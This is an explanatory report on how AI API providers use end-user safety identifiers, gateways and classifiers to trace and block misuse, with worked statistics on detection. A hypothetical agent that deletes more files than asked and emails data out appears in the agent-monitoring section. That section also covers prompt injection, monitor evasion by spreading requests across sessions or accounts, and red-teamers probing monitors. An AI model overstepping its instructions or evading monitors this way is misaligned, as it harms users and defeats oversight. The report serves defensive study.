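| Meta | `safety_identifier`, according to Vercel | Opaque code, according to Vercel | Detecting abuse by one user, according to Vercel |

A field labelled "user" may be meant for tracking costs rather than abuse. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers tag requests for this purpose, and its sample request has a tag named `user` containing a plain email address, alice@example.com. A developer who did the same in a safety field would be sending information that OpenAI and Anthropic ask developers to leave out.

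### What gateways do to the code

Each provider has its own name for the field, so a gateway has to put the identifier in the right one. The tutoring company gives Vercel one code for the student. Vercel sends that code in `safety_identifier` for an OpenAI model, even when the model runs on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, and in `metadata.user_id` for an Anthropic model. If one provider is unavailable and Vercel switches to another, it sends the new provider the same code.

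Vercel passes a user code to OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. It sends the code in the old `user` field, and doesn't send one to other providers' embedding models. Developers can also set the code in several places at once. Vercel then follows an order of precedence, so a company with conflicting settings needs to know which value was sent.

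Vercel limits codes to 64 characters, and for requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format it cuts off anything beyond that. If the company started every code with a long description of the product, region and school, two students' codes could differ only in the part Vercel cut off, and the provider would receive the same code for both.

When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter uses the tutoring company's code to create its own hashed identity, which it sends instead of the code itself. The provider can still connect the student's requests to one another if her code stays the same. But the company has never seen the hashed identity and can't look it up in its records without OpenRouter's help.

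If the tutoring company sends no code, OpenRouter uses one identity for the company's whole account. The provider can then distinguish the company from OpenRouter's other customers, but the 50,000 students look like one user, so a block meant for one student can affect them all.

OpenRouter also lets organizations register their user codes in advance. Registering a code doesn't create a log-in or attribute requests, and deactivating it later doesn't stop anyone from using the model. The registered code must exactly match the one in the requests, including capitalization.

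A gateway can pass on a user identifier that the model provider rejects. In *AI Gateway*, an August 2026 post on Vercel's forum, a customer reported this fault when sending requests in Anthropic's format to an OpenAI model through Vercel's gateway. Vercel copied `metadata.user_id` unchanged into OpenAI's `safety_identifier`, and OpenAI rejected any value longer than 64 characters. Vercel then retried the request under its own OpenAI credential and reported success.

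A customer had set up Vercel's gateway to use his own OpenAI key. The gateway used that key when the user identifier was 64 characters long, but when it was 65, the request reached OpenAI from Vercel's account, so the traffic appeared to belong to Vercel instead of the customer. Nothing in the response showed him this.

He had noticed the problem because of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he said fills `metadata.user_id` with about 158 characters containing a device number, an account number and a session number. He suggested that Vercel shorten or hash such values, and thought a hash would serve the field's purpose. But the session number presumably changes with each session, so a hash of the whole string would change too, and the provider would treat each session as a new user. Shortening the string to its first 64 characters would keep the device number but none of the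 account number, so the result would identify a device instead of a user.

### Five properties of a useful code

These faults suggest what a provider needs from an identifier if it is to separate one user from another:

- **One code per person.** The same student doesn't appear under several codes.
- **One person per code.** Two students never share a code.
- **Stability.** The student's code next month is the same as today's.
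- **Known scope.** The provider knows what the code covers: which application it belongs to, and whether it stands for an account, a device or a single visit.
- **Truthfulness.** The developer really has attached the code of the user who made the request.

Scope is the easiest of these to overlook. The tutoring company and a recipe application may both have a user number 17, and a provider that compared codes without also comparing API keys would treat the two people as the same user. The field also accepts almost any string. OpenAI permits both account codes and session IDs, which can look identical.

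Real applications fail these tests in different ways. The first two columns of the table cover the case where the developer gives each account one lasting code.

| | Family sharing a log-in | Person with two accounts | New session ID on every visit | Same constant for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code per person | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One person per code | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| Stability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
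| Known scope | Only if the provider knows that it means an account | Only if the provider knows that it means an account | Only if the provider knows that it means a visit | No |
| Truthfulness | Yes, about the account | Yes, about the accounts | Yes, about the visit | No |

One identifier can cover several people even when the developer has done everything right. If a mother pays for a tutoring application and her three children use it under her log-in, the provider receives the youngest child's fractions, the eldest's chemistry and the mother's occasional questions as the work of one user. If the eldest asks for something forbidden, the identifier leads to the mother's account, and a block would also stop the youngest from getting help with fractions. The developer could offer each child a separate profile and identifier, but it couldn't make them use the right one.

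A person with two accounts causes the opposite error. A student might legitimately have one account through school and another at home, and the provider would count them as two light users. This doesn't matter for ordinary homework, but it does when warning signs are split between the accounts and neither has enough to attract attention, or when a blocked user returns under a new account. OpenAI asks developers to have controls against blocked users returning, since only the developer is in a position to notice.

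A session ID that changes with every visit is less useful than an ID that persists across visits. It still lets a provider connect the questions someone asks during one visit, which may be enough to show that harmless-looking questions are harmful together. The provider can't link one visit to the next, but for a preview without log-in, this may be the best an honest developer can do. A developer that also gives logged-in users a new ID each time discards information it already has, and OpenRouter specifically warns against random IDs that change between requests.

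Sending the same constant for every student is worse than sending nothing, because it makes them all look like one user, while a provider that receives no code knows it can't separate them. A constant is also stable and gives each student exactly one code, so a developer who tested only those properties would miss the problem.

A developer who sends the same identifier for every user isn't necessarily being dishonest. OpenAI's sample requests contain the value `user_123456`, and a hurried programmer could copy the sample and forget to replace the value. A constant might also be left over from when the `user` field affected caching. A provider could suspect a mistake if one "user" asked thousands of questions an hour in several languages, but it still couldn't sort the questions by end user afterwards.

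### What the provider has to take on trust

When OpenAI receives the code `c41f09e7b2`, it relies on the developer's claim that one particular user made the request and has no direct proof. The developer created the code, and only the developer saw the student log in. If a fault in the developer's software attached one student's code to another's question, the request would still look normal.

Developers have a good reason to send accurate codes, since doing so makes it less likely that one student's misuse will cut off everyone else. A developer who is involved in the misuse, or who doesn't expect to keep the account for long, has less reason to be accurate and could send false codes. Codes are therefore most reliable when the developer is honest and one of its users isn't, which is the situation OpenAI describes when it recommends them.

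Some systems give the recipient better evidence. A business can have its employees log in through Microsoft's Entra ID and pass on a token, a digital pass that Microsoft issues for that user and the developer can't simply make up. But Microsoft applies its data security policies for AI both to requests that carry such a token and to requests where the developer has only added the user's details, so for this purpose it also accepts the developer's word. The tutoring company would have trouble using tokens because many of its students have no Entra account.

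### Codes for AI systems

Some proposals would also give identifiers to AI systems themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, which for most purposes means one chat session with one user. The ID would combine a unique string with information about the instance, such as its safety certifications, past incidents or the company running it.

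An end-user identifier helps the provider learn which person is using its model. An ID for an AI system would help an outside party, such as a hotel that receives a booking from an AI assistant, learn what it is dealing with and whom to contact if something goes wrong. If a student asked an AI tutor a question in the morning and opened a new chat in the afternoon, both chats would have the same end-user identifier but different instance IDs.

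Chan and colleagues consider adding a user identifier to an AI instance's ID, but think this may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company uses an AI system to work with critical infrastructure. They also suggest linking an instance's ID to the IDs of any further instances it creates. If somebody told one assistant to start a hundred others for an influence campaign, an investigator could follow the links back to the first.

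Chan and colleagues' account of what makes an ID verifiable also applies to end-user identifiers. The recipient needs to know that nobody changed the ID on the way, that the claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to the instance in question. Digital signatures can help with the first two. If the tutoring company signed each student's code, OpenAI could detect whether a gateway had altered it and confirm that it came from the company. But Chan and colleagues add that the recipient must also trust the author, and a signature doesn't show that the author is trustworthy. The company could validly sign the wrong student's code, or the same constant 50,000 times.

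## How a flagged request is traced to a person

Suppose someone with an account at the tutoring company spends several evenings asking how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The questions reach OpenAI under the company's API key, along with the code the company sends to identify that account. OpenAI has to notice the questions, connect them to the code and tell the company, which then has to work out which person the code belongs to.

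### From a rating to a block

OpenAI first rates the content that passes through its models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, describes a two-stage check for biology. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model classifies the answer under OpenAI's categories of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The most serious category is help with weaponization, followed by "high risk dual use" biology, which might be useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers, and then general explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work. A homework question about how vaccines work would go to the reasoning model, which should let the answer through.

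OpenAI expects anyone planning serious harm to probe its models for weeks or months, so it can learn more from a pattern of requests than from a single one. Such a person would probably trigger its safeguards many times. When testers on Gray Swan, a platform for attacking AI safeguards, tried to get bioweapons information out of GPT-5, the safeguards stopped them an average of once every four messages.

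For an organization, OpenAI describes three steps:

1. OpenAI sorts each request by risk.
2. If the organization's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to the model.

OpenAI doesn't publish the levels or explain how many requests count as "repeatedly", and it warns that the criteria may change with new models. Developers therefore can't calculate how close they are to a warning.

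If the developer sends user codes, OpenAI can act against a single user instead. The mildest measure is to hold back a suspicious user's streamed answer until OpenAI has run more checks. The text starts to appear only if the answer passes. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner in the meantime, so an honest student might notice only that the tutor has become slow.

When OpenAI has high confidence that a user broke its policies, it blocks the code. Every later request with that code gets an `identifier blocked` error. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. The scope of the block isn't quite clear, because OpenAI describes it as a complete loss of access to its models but mentions the error only for GPT-5 requests. The sample code beside that description uses a newer model, so the mention of GPT-5 may be out of date.

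Sending codes is optional. However, OpenAI said in the system card that if it saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the developer start using the field, and might revoke access if the developer declined.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether a developer is seeking dangerous information or one of the developer's users is doing so without the developer's knowledge. It looks for signs that a developer is trying to get around its safeguards, and can respond by withholding answers, reviewing the account or suspending it. OpenAI says its tests with outside attackers validated the system for telling the two apart, but the published results mostly concern whether the attackers could get dangerous answers and include no figure for how often OpenAI identified the right party.

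### Shorter penalties for cyber activity

OpenAI applies different rules when its monitoring detects suspicious cybersecurity work. It describes the loss of access as temporary and lets the customer contest it.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Action against one user's code | Block that OpenAI can't currently lift | Temporary suspension, after human review and warnings |
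| Action against the organization | Loss of access if the requests continue after a warning | Temporary suspension, possible if the developer sends no separate codes |
| The seven days | Usual time allowed after a warning | Apparently the length of a suspension |
| Error | `identifier blocked`, for a blocked code | `cyber_policy` |
| Way back | None described for a blocked code | Request to OpenAI's support staff |

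The two seven-day periods are easy to confuse. A tutoring company with a biology warning has about a week to find the user and stop the requests, whereas a company under a cyber suspension has already lost access. The suspended company would contact support if it needed access back before the week ended.

OpenAI says its cyber checks are still being calibrated and will occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, which is a good reason to make the penalty temporary. The biology monitor also makes mistakes, but the resulting blocks have no end date.

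### What the developer receives

In June 2026 OpenAI added a dashboard that shows developers their blocked requests by safety identifier, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI now also sends notices that a developer's software can handle automatically. The notices seem more recent, since OpenAI did not mention them in its safety guide that June.

The notices are webhooks, messages that OpenAI sends to a web address the developer has chosen. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* lists one for a warning and another for a deactivation, each concerning a safety identifier in the developer's organization. The message contains little more than a case number, which the company's server uses to fetch the case itself. Going by the fields in OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for these records, a case might look like this:

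```
id:                 (the case number)
created_at:         (when OpenAI opened the case)
entity_identifier:  c41f09e7b2...
notice:             warning
reason:             (a short text, or nothing)
```

OpenAI doesn't define `entity_identifier`, but it presumably holds the code the company sent, since the notices concern safety identifiers. The company can look up the code in a table of its accounts. If it kept no table, it can run all 50,000 accounts through the process that produced the codes and find the match. This won't work if the company has since changed the process or deleted the account.

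A case has no field for the question, the answer or the request number. If OpenAI also leaves the reason empty, the company using the API knows which student to look at but not what she is supposed to have done. It may find some of the blocked requests on the dashboard. Otherwise it has to search its own copy of her conversations, if it keeps one.

If a gateway sent the request from its own OpenAI account, OpenAI would presumably notify the gateway instead. A gateway that replaces user codes with its own, as OpenRouter does, would then have to convert its code back to the original for the company.

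### Who can put a name to the code

By now OpenAI has the questions, their ratings and the code attached to them, but it can't match the code to a name. The tutoring company has the name and email address on the account, a history of log-ins and perhaps the conversation. It could have found the conversation in its own logs without OpenAI's help, but a company with 50,000 users may never read them.

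Often nobody outside the developer's company needs the user's name. The developer receives the notice, finds the account, reads the conversation and decides whether to suspend the user. OpenAI suggests passing the notices to whoever handles the developer's investigations or support, and doesn't ask for the user's name in return.

In extreme cases, OpenAI may report users to law enforcement. If the person used ChatGPT, OpenAI could give the police their account details. If they used the tutoring application, OpenAI would have the text, the code and whatever it knows about the company. The police would then have to take the code to the company, probably with a court order or a similar legal demand if the company refused to help. Organization verification helps because it gives the police a real company to approach. If that company is in another country, or its traffic reaches OpenAI through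 a gateway, the police may need to make several requests under different laws.

### How long the evidence lasts

Records may expire before a slow inquiry reaches them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what four vendors had documented in May 2026 about identifying API customers and keeping logs, as part of a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models during use rather than training. Under one of these mechanisms, "authenticated account identity and request tracing", a provider verifies each API customer, keeps request logs that it can link to that customer, and gives regulators or auditors access under documented procedures.

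| Vendor | Identity of the customer | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Administrative records of users, projects and API keys | Abuse-monitoring logs kept for 30 days by default; some customers can have their content left out |
| Anthropic | Identity documents, biometric data and age checks in defined circumstances | Ansari cites security certifications but gives no retention period |
| Google Vertex AI | Audit logs of administrative activity, always on; logs of data access if the customer enables them | Abuse monitoring in a 90-day standard tier and a 60-day tier for certain powerful models |
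| AWS Bedrock | Amazon's general system for identifying customers and their staff | Amazon's general audit log, CloudTrail |

Google's 60-day tier includes several Anthropic models that Google also sells, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The 90 and 60 days are presumably how long Google keeps the material.

Ansari rates the mechanism as "currently deployable", which means that a major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, not that the mechanism would withstand someone determined to defeat it. Ansari also judged it against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability, and found it adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. The other six didn't apply. Across the whole taxonomy, Ansari found that readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates. The deployer here is the tutoring company, and the mechanism doesn't extend beyond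 it to the student.

Suppose the police ask about the virus questions 45 days after somebody typed them. Under the default retention period, OpenAI would normally have deleted its abuse-monitoring logs by then, unless it had kept them for an investigation. The tutoring company might still have the account but not the conversation. In that case, the police could learn whose code it was but not establish what that person wrote.

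Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep the content of their requests after answering them. OpenAI still screens the answers for biological and chemical risk as it produces them, and can act on what it finds. For cyber activity, it adds blocks on individual requests for these customers to the usual suspensions, perhaps because it can't go back to the text later.

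A developer with zero data retention can still lose access over one user's conduct, but OpenAI has no text to reread if the user disputes the flag. The developer may hold the only copy of the conversation. If the developer keeps no copy either, only the automated rating remains, and nobody can check it against the conversation.

### A stolen account

Someone who steals a student's password can ask the tutor questions under her code. OpenAI can distinguish these requests from hers only by their content. The tutoring company has a better chance of noticing, because it can see that the log-in came from an unfamiliar device or that someone reset the password the day before. But it has to check for these signs, because the case record would be the same whether the student or the thief had typed the questions.

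OpenAI may restrict an OpenAI account if someone else seems to have gained access to it, but it doesn't treat the restriction as a safety suspension. Anyone appealing a warning or a closure can give the dates of suspected unauthorized access and explain what they did to secure the account.

The student has no OpenAI account, so OpenAI can't send her a warning email with an appeal link. She has to appeal to the tutoring company instead, and even if she convinces it, the company can't get OpenAI to unblock her code. The company could give her a new code, but to OpenAI this would look the same as letting a banned user back in, so the company would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

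Someone using a stolen API key doesn't have to log in through the company, so the user identifier in a flagged request may not match any account. When that happens, the company should check whether its key has leaked, although a programming fault could also cause the mismatch.

### A false alarm against a biologist

Suppose a vaccine researcher uses a literature assistant that a small software company built on OpenAI's API. She asks in increasing detail how a virus adapts to new hosts, and OpenAI blocks her user identifier. The software company looks up the identifier and finds her real name, her university address and a log-in from her office. The company has identified her correctly, but she has done nothing wrong.

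The monitor may have misclassified her questions. OpenAI tested the reasoning model that sorts biology conversations on a deliberately hard set of examples, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. The model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material (its recall), but about 35% of its flags were wrong (a precision of 64.7%). OpenAI chose this balance to catch more dangerous exchanges, even though it meant sometimes blocking safe ones.

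The figure of 35 doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. Everyday biology questions are easier to recognise as harmless than the test examples, which should reduce errors. But dangerous questions are also much rarer in ordinary traffic, so any given flag is less likely to be correct. If a million biology requests included 100 dangerous ones, and the model caught 84 of those and wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless requests, it would raise nearly 1,100 flags, of which about 8% would be correct. These numbers are invented, apart from the 84% recall, but they show why OpenAI would want repeated flags and a human reviewer before banning anybody. OpenAI uses both automated systems and experts in biological threats to decide on bans.

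The monitor may also have flagged her questions correctly. OpenAI's high-risk category includes work that could lead to vaccines and medicines, because the same help could serve an attacker. A reviewer who sees only the text and a code can't check where she works. The software company can, but it may not know enough biology to judge the questions. OpenAI's special access for approved life-science organizations wouldn't help her either, because she is using someone else's application.

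### A user who comes back

A blocked user who opens a new account with the tutoring company normally gets a new code. The old block doesn't apply to it, and OpenAI's record of warnings starts over.

OpenAI says its enforcement includes measures against one person using several accounts. These are easiest to apply to people who register with it directly. For users of other companies' applications, OpenAI has only the text and the user identifiers, and depends largely on the developer. It reminds developers that their whole organization can lose access after repeated violations, which gives them a reason to keep blocked users out.

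How well a company can recognize a blocked user who opens a second account depends on what it asked for at registration. If it has only an email address, it may have nothing to compare. A shared payment card is stronger evidence, but the card may belong to a mother whose two children each have an account, and banning the second account could punish one child for what the other did. The company therefore has to decide how sure it must be that two accounts belong to the same person before it bans the second, and user identifiers don't help with that decision.

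### An agent that does more than its user asked

In the cases so far, someone typed a question, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can take actions its user never typed instructions for.

Suppose the tutoring company gives schools an assistant that can manage files. An administrator asks it to delete last year's class lists from a shared folder. The assistant also deletes this year's lists and emails a copy to an address it found in one of them. The company sent the administrator's code with every request. The code correctly links the requests to her session, but it doesn't show whether she wanted the email sent.

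OpenAI introduced a separate monitoring system for agents with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The system reviews the model's reasoning and actions when an agent opens or moves sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and looks for signs that the agent misread its instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* cautions that a flag "does not establish that the user violated a policy". A flag also does not establish that the agent went against its instructions, only that somebody should review what the agent did.

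The resulting alert is a different record from a safety case, with different contents:

| | Safety case | Misalignment alert |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A user's code | What an agent did |
| Leads to | An account | One request and its response |
| Possible labels | Warning or deactivation | Possibly unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other" |
| OpenAI's action | Warning the user's code or cutting it off | Sometimes stopping the conversation |

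An alert has no field for the user's code, and a case has none for the request. The tutoring company can connect an alert to the administrator only if it saved the request number with her account when it sent the request. OpenAI advises developers to keep request numbers and records of what the agent did, and to have the user or whoever is responsible for the task check the agent's actions against the intended work.

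That comparison may come late because the monitoring runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each action. The lists could be gone and the email sent before OpenAI stops anything. The `request_paused` field shows that OpenAI registered a block, but it doesn't confirm that the agent had stopped. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface isn't covered, and OpenAI warns that the alerts don't form a complete audit history. For requests under zero data retention, the reason may be missing, though OpenAI makes a fuller explanation temporarily available for some.

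In ChatGPT, a user whose agent OpenAI has paused can sometimes read the findings and let the agent continue. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that this isn't possible through the API, where a stopped conversation cannot be resumed. OpenAI suggests that developers build a screen where users can review what the agent did. The administrator could use such a screen to object that she never asked for the email, and the company would have a record of her objection.

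The same event could trigger both systems. If a user told an agent to test her own website and the agent went on to attack somebody else's, the cyber checks might count the attack against her code while the misalignment monitor flagged the agent's conduct. OpenAI doesn't explain whether an alert about the agent would count in the user's favour when the company reviews her code.

A stranger may also have caused the flagged request through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email for an agent to read and follow. The agent's actions would still go out under the administrator's code, and the attacker wouldn't appear in the company's list of users.

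To judge what the administrator intended, the company needs her original instruction, the material the agent read and the actions it took. It would help if the application had asked her to approve the deletion and the email first. OpenAI recommends human approval as a safeguard for consequential actions, and a saved approval would also be good evidence of what the user agreed to, although people sometimes click "yes" without reading.

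### How much a match proves

OpenAI tells developers that safety identifiers provide "a stable way to trace activity back to an individual end user". Strictly, they trace it to an account. To conclude that a named student deliberately asked for weapons information, an investigator has to accept all of the following:

- OpenAI rated the questions correctly.
- The company attached the right code.
- The name on the account is real.
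- The student was using the account at the time.
- She meant to ask for what she got.

Suppose the investigator thinks each of these five is 95% likely to be true, regardless of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If the company never checked names, and the investigator thinks the account name is only 50% likely to be real, the chance falls to about 41%. Real investigators can't quantify their doubts this exactly, and the doubts may not be independent, but several small doubts can add up to a large one even when every record matches.

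Reading the conversation can help a reviewer judge whether the rating was right and what the student meant. If the log-in came from her usual phone and the request came in the middle of a chat about her own coursework, a thief is less likely, but her brother could still have sent it. An identity check at registration would make it more likely that the name on the account is correct.

If the developer is honest and its software works, a matched identifier is strong evidence that the requests came from one account. That is enough to pause the account while the company finds out what happened. The match is only a lead in a case against a named person, so a school or court that wants to punish her should ask for the conversation and for evidence of who was at the keyboard.

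## What a provider cannot see when one key serves everyone

If the tutoring company never sends user codes, OpenAI can't link one student's requests over time, compare her with other students, or cut her off without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI also learns less about how people use its models.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists six kinds of information that may help a provider decide whether someone is trying to misuse a model. Three remain available under a shared key: the prompt, the model's first response to it, and the earlier part of the conversation, which an application usually sends with each new message. The provider loses the user's past conversations and any background information about her. It still receives other users' conversations, the sixth kind, but can't separate them from hers. According to the paper, a provider may also choose to do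 without some of this information because of cost, privacy or the friction of KYC checks.

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) quotes press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people might ask the last question before a holiday, so on its own it would give a provider little reason for concern. If he had asked each question in a separate conversation, through an application that sent no user identifiers, the provider would have had no record connecting them.

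### One harmful user among 50,000

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the loss. The company's 50,000 students each send 20 harmless requests a month, or one million in total, and OpenAI's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 1,000. Another user sends 40 harmful requests, and the classifier catches 20 of them.

Under one key, OpenAI counts about 1,020 flags for the company, but the number of false flags varies by chance from month to month. If every harmless request has the same independent chance of a false flag, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically is from its average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. The 20 extra flags are well within that. More than a quarter of months without any harmful user would produce at least 1,020 flags.

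OpenAI could investigate whenever the count reached about 1,095, which is three standard deviations above average. The harmful user would then have to send around 190 requests in a month, rather than 40, before the company's total typically reached that level.

Now suppose the company sends a separate code for each user. The classifier makes the same mistakes, but OpenAI can count the flags for each code:

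| Flags in one month | Harmless users expected |
|---|---|
| None | About 49,010 |
| One | About 981 |
| Two | About 9 |
| Three or more | About 0.06 |

The harmful user has 20 flags. A harmless user, with an expected value of 0.06, would take about a year and a half on average to reach even three. User identifiers help because they show that the false flags are spread across nearly 1,000 people, while the correct ones all belong to one person.

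OpenAI can count one user's 20 flags only if it can link that user's requests, and it needs other users' counts to know whether 20 is unusual. In an application for security researchers, many honest users might collect 20 flags a month.

The codes also let OpenAI block an individual user. If it could only refuse flagged requests, the user would still get answers to the 20 harmful requests that the classifier missed. If it blocked the user at the third flag, the user would send six harmful requests on average and get answers to three. This assumes that OpenAI acts immediately and that the user doesn't come back under another code.

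A small company would lose much less by sending no codes. With 100 students, it would have about two false flags a month, so 20 more would be obvious even under one key. Those 20 would be less than three standard deviations above the usual count only if the company had more than about 2,200 students. Shared keys therefore hide individual users best in large applications, where suspending the whole company would also affect the most people.

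OpenAI could have somebody read all 1,020 flagged requests, which would take 34 hours at two minutes each. The reader might notice that 20 of them were about the same virus. That might be worth doing when the possible harm is very serious, but it would mean reading about 1,000 harmless requests to find 20 harmful ones, and it would be impossible if OpenAI hadn't kept the text.

### When false flags cluster

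The calculation assumed that the classifier was equally likely to misjudge any harmless request. In practice, its mistakes probably fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

Suppose 200 of the students are taking an advanced course on infectious disease, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their requests. If it makes slightly fewer mistakes on everyone else, the company's total stays at about 1,000 false flags a month, and nothing changes under one key. With codes, about 15 of the 200 would reach three flags in a month, so a rule that blocked users at the third flag would block these harmless students along with the harmful user.

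A threshold of ten flags would spare nearly all of them, but not a teacher on the same course who sent 400 questions while preparing lessons. At the same 5% error rate, she would also get about 20 flags. OpenAI could look at the share of each user's requests that the classifier flags, which would be 5% for her and 50% for the harmful user. But a harmful user who also sent many ordinary homework questions would have a low share too, so at some point a person has to read the conversations.

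A developer described one possible source of such clusters in *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. He reported that OpenAI's moderation tool could score the same question ten times higher for harassment if it named Trump instead of Biden. If he was right, an application about American politics would get many false flags, mostly on its most active users.

A shared key is even less informative when false flags cluster in time. If every biology class studied viruses in March, the company's false flags might rise by hundreds that month. The standard deviation of 32 doesn't account for such surges, so the real total would probably vary more.

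Each user's code also has to stay the same across visits. If the company sends a new session code on every visit, and the harmful user asks one question per visit, the 20 flags would be spread across 20 codes, one per code, and look just like the roughly 1,000 false ones.

If the user instead asked four questions on each of ten visits, about seven of the ten codes would have two or more flags. If honest students also asked four questions per visit, OpenAI would expect only one or two of their codes to have that many, so it would have good reason to think something was wrong at the company. But the seven codes would look like seven different people, and blocking them would not affect the user's next visit.

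### Misuse by the customer itself

The misuse indicators that Javadi and colleagues proposed in 2020 don't need user codes. For face recognition, they suggested that a provider look for customers who send requests at a high rate, submit images containing many faces, or analyse many different faces, since any of these could mean the customer is watching a population. Repeated searches for one face could mean the customer is tracking somebody. A customer that often submits pictures containing both faces and placards may be screening a protest.

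These indicators make sense when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If a company runs a surveillance system, most of its traffic is part of the misuse, and the provider doesn't need to know which employee operated the camera. Separate codes could make the pattern harder to see if each operator searched for only a few faces. But at the tutoring company, 40 of 1,000,040 requests are harmful, or 0.004%, so the company's overall behavior barely changes.

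Javadi and colleagues didn't test the indicators, and cautioned that they would often only suggest misuse. They also noted that some providers might prefer to "play dumb" for legal reasons. Under European law at the time, a company that merely hosted other people's material could avoid liability for anything illegal it didn't know about. Monitoring could give it that knowledge, and therefore a duty to act. It was unclear whether companies selling AI services qualified for this protection.

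### Experiments with a user's history

Later experiments tested whether seeing a user's earlier requests helps a detector catch misuse that someone spreads over several harmless-looking ones.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues derived harmful requests from biology questions that safety-trained models refused, and harmless requests from biology questions that models answered. They then tested how well detectors could tell the two kinds of request apart. For the test with histories, they simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. The detector kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judged them together.

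They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. When given the history, their task-trained version of Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, improved from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse on single requests but gained much more from the history, perhaps because it was better at working out how the requests fitted together. The comparison is imperfect because judging a request and judging a user are different tasks.

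Brown and colleagues also found that false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history. This is a problem for the tutoring company, because a harmful user might also do real homework there. The experiment assumed that the provider could trace all of a user's requests to that user, which it can't do under a shared key.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three detectors on 336 scenarios drawn partly from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The first detector judged each session separately. The second picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together. The third, Magnet, used a list of the components needed for particular kinds of harm to check which ones the model had already given the user in any session. It flagged the user once enough were present.

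| Detector | Precision: share of its flags that were correct | Recall: share of attacks it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | About 95%, calculated from its other scores | 75.0% |

Isak and Dressman emphasise that Magnet did best, but its recall was only three percentage points higher than the second detector's. Both had recall at least 27 points higher than the detector that judged sessions separately. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the user's whole history, and a provider that could link the sessions might get much of it with a fairly simple method.

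As with OpenAI's biology monitor, Magnet's precision would be lower in ordinary traffic. If half the scenarios in Isak and Dressman's balanced set were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged roughly 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 50,000 harmless students would produce nearly 1,800 false alarms. The real rate might be lower, because the harmless scenarios apparently included failed attacks, which look more suspicious than chemistry homework.

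The tests covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and an incendiary device. Magnet's list has to come from experts, so it would miss any kind of harm those experts hadn't described. Isak and Dressman assumed each attacker used a single user ID. They leave open which other signs, such as payment details or devices, would still link a person's activity across several accounts.

Their results on harmless traffic differ somewhat from those of the 2025 experiment. Adding harmless sessions to an attacker's history made relatively little difference to their detectors, although their introduction claims that it weakened the second detector. The two experiments used different detectors and data, so it's hard to know which result would hold for real users.

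### Linking requests without a code

A provider can also look for similar requests, whoever sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that does this across many accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other users, and if a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews several of its requests together.

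The test mixed simulated cyberattacks into harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At another setting, the new monitor caught 85% of attacks while disrupting 4.3% of harmless conversations, whereas the ordinary monitor disrupted about 9% to catch as many. Roughly 99% of requests took hardly any longer than before, because the system rarely used the second model.

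In principle, this method could find the 20 flagged virus questions under the tutoring company's key without any user codes. But it couldn't distinguish one person asking all of them from 20 classmates with the same assignment. The company's traffic is also much more lopsided, with 25,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. If the 50,000 students each had five conversations a month, an error rate of 1.47% would disrupt about 3,700 conversations a month.

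When codes are missing, similar text can therefore help a provider decide what to investigate, but it is weak grounds for punishing anyone. It can also help alongside codes, since people sometimes spread misuse over several accounts. In the 2026 experiment, six testers spent two months trying to get past the monitor. The monitor was good at catching those who reused variants of the same attack, even when they had changed user IDs.

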